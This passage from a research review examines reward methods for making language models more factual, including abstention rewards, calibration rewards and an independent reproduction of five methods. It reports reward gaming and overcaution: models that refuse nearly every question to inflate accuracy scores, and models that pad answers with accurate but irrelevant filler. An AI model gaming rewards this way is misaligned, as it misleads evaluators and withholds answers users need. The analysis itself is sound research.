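| Released settings, with it | 0.9% | 98.4% |

Four of the five runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions, and its responses shrank from 344 to 89 tokens. Repairing the fact check made no difference. The only run that avoided collapse followed the paper's full recipe, but its model refused just 0.2% of questions throughout and ended with an average reward of about −0.64, although refusing would have earned much more. The initial supervised training had probably made refusals too rare to reinforce. In one test, that training reduced refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%.

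Amatya and colleagues also tested the checkpoint that Ren and colleagues had released, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, similar to the published gain. But this measure excludes refusals:

| | Starting model | Released KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 (10.2%) | 465 (93.0%) |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |

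The trained model's score nearly tripled while its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The model made 407 fewer errors, so it is still less likely to mislead a user, but a program that refused every question would have made no errors. With so few correct answers, the test can't show that the model learned which questions it could answer.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

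All of these rewards build one threshold into the model, although a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give its best answer along with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Users can then apply a break-even point of their own. The method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

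$$r=a-(q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest, at $p^2$, when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

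Some scoring rules can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best guess. Suppose the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome replaces the Brier term. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, and a stated confidence of 30%, then earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules avoid this problem if correctness has enough weight in the reward.

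Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on questions that came with up to ten supporting paragraphs, though the relevant ones had sometimes been removed. Calibration error was measured by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The other columns cover six datasets that the model did not train on.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
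|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, too much for a user to rely on a precise threshold. A correct answer also got higher confidence than an incorrect one only about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even so, the term added to the reward helped, because training on correctness alone made calibration on those datasets worse than it was before training.

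An advantage over rewarding abstention is that the model always answers, so it cannot increase its reward by refusing every question. The approach resembles Band and colleagues' method for long answers, which also lets the reader decide what to do with an uncertain claim.

### How often deployed models guess

Leading commercial models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026).

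A model can have a low rate without knowing much. By the same formula, the released KnowRL model has a rate of 6.6% on SimpleQA, though it answered two of 500 questions correctly.

Training a model to abstain can produce differences this large. By the same measure, TruthRL lowered Llama's rate on CRAG with documents from 85% to 45%. In the search-agent experiments, the rate was 97% without a reward for abstaining and 29% with AWA-RL at $\gamma=1$. However, supervised examples of declining to answer, instructions in the prompt, or the amount of reasoning could also change how often a commercial model guesses.

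OpenAI researchers helped write *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and most of the researchers behind TruthRL work at Meta, but neither paper describes the rewards the companies used for their commercial models. The AA-Omniscience rates come from finished systems that differ in many ways, so they can't show whether a reward for abstaining, or any other part of training, caused the gap between 4% and 59%.

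## Do the published gains hold up when others repeat the work?

The people who proposed each method reported most of the published gains, using models, data and metrics they chose themselves. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to repeat several of these results. They rebuilt two methods that train offline, FLAME and FactAlign, and three that train online: KnowRL, FAITH and a method by Xilun Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

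None of the five published gains was reproduced in full. But many of the reproductions were smaller than the originals or lacked a component, so a missing gain is not always evidence against the method.

The five original papers share no starting model or test set. FAITH's metric also gives credit for some refusals, while KnowRL's leaves them out. Amatya and colleagues therefore tested each method in a set-up close to its original one, then applied all five to one starting model. They asked all five groups of authors about differences between the papers and the released code, but only FAITH's authors had replied when the study came out.

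### How FAITH works

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a model to answer short questions with the help of an estimate of what it knows. The model first answers each training question six times. If none of the six answers is correct, the researchers assume that it lacks the fact, since a model with an even chance of being right would miss six times in a row only 1.6% of the time. They also calculate the semantic entropy of the answers:

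$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x)$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ has the meaning $c$. The entropy is zero if all six answers mean the same thing. Together, the two measurements give four "knowledge states":

| | Answers agree | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one is correct** | Knows the fact and states it consistently | Knows the fact but states it unreliably |
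| **None is correct** | Lacks the fact but repeats one answer | Lacks the fact and varies its answers |

Dong and colleagues call the states in the left column honest, although a model can repeat the same wrong answer six times. They write the state into the prompt in words, fine-tune the model on the correct short answers, and then train it with PPO. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus or penalty of 1 or 2 points that depends on the state. Each question has only one state, so the bonus or penalty can't make one answer to a question score higher than another. The formula also gives no credit for declining to answer. When the trained model is used, one extra model predicts the state, and another revises the answer using three Wikipedia passages.

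With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61.5% of the questions whose answers it had already learned, averaged over three question sets. The full system reached 74.3%. Most of the gain came from adding the state during supervised fine-tuning, which alone raised the score to 72.3%. PPO added 1.5 points and the revision step 0.5, so reinforcement learning contributed little even in the original results.

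### Repeating the original experiments

The table compares published changes with those in the reproductions. Figures are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, compared with ordinary DPO | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, released Llama 3 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
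| FactAlign | F1@100, Gemma 2B trained again | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | +4.5 claims | −1.2 claims |
| FAITH | Precision gained from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

KnowRL's released model also reproduced its published gain, but only by refusing 93% of questions.

FLAME's code is not public, so Amatya and colleagues reconstructed its data and trained four versions of Llama 2 70B. The reconstructed FLAME's biographies scored 54.2%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary DPO and 53.9% after fine-tuning alone. FLAME again avoided the accuracy loss of ordinary DPO, but its lead over fine-tuning alone shrank from the published 3.2 points to 0.3. On FAVA, another set of questions that need long factual answers, it scored lowest of the four.

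Researchers who repeated the work could not reproduce the finding that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness. They had to substitute other reward models for the originals and use a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, so they cannot identify the cause of the difference. Some of the problem may have arisen before preference training, because FLAME's version of supervised fine-tuning had a lower win rate than the ordinary version (19.3% versus 26.1%).

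The improvement in FactAlign's released model appears to be real, though smaller than published. The researchers had found that scoring the same model twice could give results 1.5 points apart, so they scored the released model and its starting model in a single session on the same 190 prompts. Supported claims per answer rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The total barely changed, so the gain didn't come from making more claims.

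The failed retraining is a weaker test of FactAlign because it left out the general preference data that the full recipe includes. The original experiments also showed a slight loss without that data. The failed retraining therefore suggests that FactAlign needs the data, but it doesn't show that the full recipe fails.

### Why the FactGRPO result is inconclusive

Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and trained a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. The reward stayed almost flat, averaging 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80. They had predicted a gain well below the published one, and they state that the result applies only to a tenth of the training budget, not to the method itself.

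The first run omitted the relevance reward by mistake. A second run included it and gave almost the same results, but the model had hardly started to exploit its reward, so the relevance reward had little to correct.

The released code sets the weight on detail, $\lambda$, to zero, which is the value Xilun Chen and colleagues report for their main model in the July 2026 version of their paper. But Amatya and colleagues list this setting as a difference between the code and the paper.

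The short run doesn't explain every difference, though. In the original study, supervised fine-tuning alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 examples for this stage, but precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The small adapter may have limited what the model learned. The two teams' scores for the model before fine-tuning also differ by nine points, so they weren't measuring precision in quite the same way.

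### Why FAITH's answers shrank to three words

For FAITH, the researchers left out the Wikipedia revision step because they didn't have its training data in time. They trained with PPO on about 10,000 of the 94,000 available questions. Precision improved clearly on one of the four question sets, changed by half a point or less on two, and fell slightly on the fourth.

The state predictor's labels were informative, since the model was correct more than twice as often on questions labelled known as on those labelled unknown. But the model almost never declined to answer, even though 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the set, were labelled unknown. This is what one would expect from training that always supplies an answer and does not reward abstaining.

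When Amatya and colleagues applied FAITH to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and asked for biographies, the average answer fell from 274 words to 3. The drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, so the main cause was probably the very short answers in the training data. The checker used in PPO also accepts any answer contained in the correct one, so it gives the model no incentive to write more.

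The researchers treat long answers as part of FAITH's purpose because the FAITH paper presents the method as a general way to improve factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving concise answers to factual questions. The biography results show that the training does not transfer to longer writing, but they provide little evidence of how well FAITH works for the short answers it was designed to give.

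### Five methods on one starting model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method, using small adapters throughout. They tested the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA:

| Model | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% / 15.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% / 47.6% / 10.8% |
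| FLAME | 3.2% / 11.7% / 85.1% | 42.4% / 46.8% / 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 15.5% / 81.3% | 43.5% / 45.4% / 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% / 14.6% / 82.2% | 40.3% / 47.3% / 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 53.4% / 41.4% | 23.1% / 40.1% / 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 95.1% / 0.0% | 17.0% / 80.1% / 2.9% |

No method improved accuracy significantly on either test. With FactGRPO and FAITH, models answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly, but only by attempting far more of them. FactGRPO added about 18 correct answers and 380 wrong ones per 1,000 questions.

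On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by about 18 points with FactGRPO and 25 with FAITH. FAITH gave many more wrong answers than the untrained model, while FactGRPO declined more questions and gave fewer wrong answers. But FactGRPO was correct on only 36.6% of the questions it attempted, compared with 46.6% for the untrained model.

The researchers tested long answers with 490 biographies and 248 general instructions that call for facts (Alpaca-Fact). They scored the answers with VeriScore, then rescored them after a language model had removed claims that didn't address the question. The table shows the biography results, and a dagger marks significant differences from the untrained model.

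| Model | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1%† | 23.7%† | 0.291† |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342† |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2%† | 0.036† |

Only two of the long-answer gains over the untrained model are significant, and neither is good evidence of a better model. FAITH's higher precision comes from one-line answers that average 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's F1@20 rose by 0.017, but the gain is not significant if $K$ is 23 instead of 20. No method made a significant gain on Alpaca-Fact.

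These comparisons could also easily miss a small improvement, despite the number of test questions, because the untrained model answered only 34 SimpleQA questions correctly. The researchers ran each method once, so they don't know how much a second run would differ.

The test of FLAME also left out an essential part of the method, in which the model learns from its own answers. The supervised training data came from Llama 2 70B instead. The starting model had also already been through extensive post-training, whereas the original FLAME recipe replaced ordinary post-training from the beginning. The benchmark therefore measures how a scaled-down version of each method performs when added to a finished chatbot.

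### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues call claims that are supported but irrelevant "filler". One biography prompt asks about Diego Suarez, a garden designer. A model trained with FactGRPO's reward minus its relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The factuality part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. Other answers described the Shaolin Temple instead of a humorist called Shaolin, or the origin of a person's name instead of their life.

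The relevance reward can add at most 0.1, and in the second run it added about 0.03 on average. Across biographies, FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims, so an answer could score well by making accurate claims about the wrong subject.

But this experiment doesn't show that training made filler more common. FactGRPO's biographies contained about 1.1 filler claims on average, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the average rose only from 4.0 to 4.4. Rewarding filler will have little effect if the model hardly learns from the reward. The longer training runs by Xilun Chen and colleagues and by Tong Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models learn to add filler.

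The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the untrained model's answers than to those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward gave the highest scores to its own model's answers, but only because every other model's answers were in the wrong format.

### Did online training do better than offline training?

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice between online and offline training matters little. Neither group did better overall than the untrained model. The researchers also tested models after supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference or reinforcement learning stage that followed changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. None of these differences was significant.

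The large TruthfulQA losses were also already present after supervised fine-tuning, when FactGRPO's accuracy was 23.6% and FAITH's was 16.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore did not cause them. FactGRPO's later training corrected 38 wrong TruthfulQA answers but made 42 correct ones wrong.

These results suggest that supervised data deserves more attention than it usually gets. They are weaker evidence that online and offline training are equivalent, because two kinds of training that barely change a model will look alike. Fuller experiments have produced conflicting results. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that offline and online training reached almost the same precision, while Tong Chen and colleagues found that online training was clearly ahead.

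*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared the two approaches on short factual questions and also found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was more accurate than DPO in 10 of 12 comparisons, covering three models and four question sets. Both exceptions were on SimpleQA, where reinforcement learning left Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B slightly less accurate than before training. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy was 30.2% before training, 30.5% after DPO and 46.4% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so these results don't show how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

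### Results from rival methods' experiments

Researchers often rerun an older method as a baseline for their own. Tong Chen and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward for comparison, which made the model more accurate but less helpful. The same reward also cut the share of unsupported claims in the smaller Qwen3-4B's long answers from 66.2% to 46.9%.

*Only Say What You Know* reran the three-part reward and found the largest gain on Llama 3.1 8B. Amatya and colleagues found almost no gain with a model from the same family. Their short training run is therefore a more likely explanation than the reward being unable to improve Llama models.

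Both groups were proposing competing methods, so they had little reason to make this baseline look good and may have spent less effort tuning it. Their evidence that the reward works is therefore more convincing than their evidence of its weaknesses.

A similar check of FLAME gave a less encouraging result. Dong and colleagues used its approach to build preference pairs for short questions, then trained with DPO. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, precision on known questions rose from 61.5% to 64.3% for Llama 3 8B but fell from 63.7% to 63.2% for Mistral 7B. FLAME was designed for long answers, so this tests its basic idea more than its full method.

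### How much the scores depend on the measurement

Amatya and colleagues also scored the same answers in different ways. For the untrained model, the scores changed as follows:

| Change in scoring | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims as supported | Biography precision | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| Count only relevant claims as supported | Alpaca-Fact precision | 61.8% | 49.1% |
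| Check against Wikipedia instead of the web | Biography precision | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 | Biography F1@K | 0.442 | 0.331 |
| Replace GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as judge | TruthfulQA accuracy | 41.6% | 46.6% |

For all the models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. Checking biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web results supported, while web results supported nearly all the claims that the articles did.

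The evidence source also changed the ranking. With web results, FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower precision than the untrained model. With Wikipedia, both had higher precision, and FactGRPO's gain was significant. Depending on the source, a researcher could therefore report that FactGRPO did nothing or that it helped. The Wikipedia check searched passages of only 25 words, so it may have missed evidence that the article contained.

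The values of $K$ in the table are all median claim counts, taken over different groups of models. The median was 29 for a single model and 5 for a group that included five versions of FAITH, which give very short answers. Changing $K$ moved every long-form method's biography score by about 0.11 but never changed the order of the methods. The choice of $K$ matters most when someone compares F1@K scores from separate papers.

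Changing the judge altered up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the other models. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice with the same settings, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1% when answers with no extracted claims scored zero, and 78.1% when the researchers left those answers out.

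### Checking VeriScore by hand

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic labels. They read the search results for each claim and marked whether the results supported it. Both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Judging support was difficult even for people, and the two researchers gave the same label in only 78% of cases.

Where the two people agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. Most of its mistakes were rejections of claims that both people considered supported. They agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

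VeriScore may therefore underestimate precision considerably. If these rates applied to every claim in an answer with a measured precision of 35%, the true share of supported claims would be about 57% ($0.35\times0.97+0.65\times0.35$). This is only a rough illustration, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the rates exclude claims the annotators disagreed on.

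The relevance filter also removed too many claims. The annotators agreed that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but that only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. Irrelevant claims therefore account for at most the 4 to 15 points of precision lost.

Such errors matter more when VeriScore is used as a training reward than when it is used to compare models' average scores. If it rejects true claims at a similar rate for every model, the ranking may still be correct. But in training, rejecting a true claim lowers the model's reward for making it, and the model can learn to replace it with something easier to confirm.
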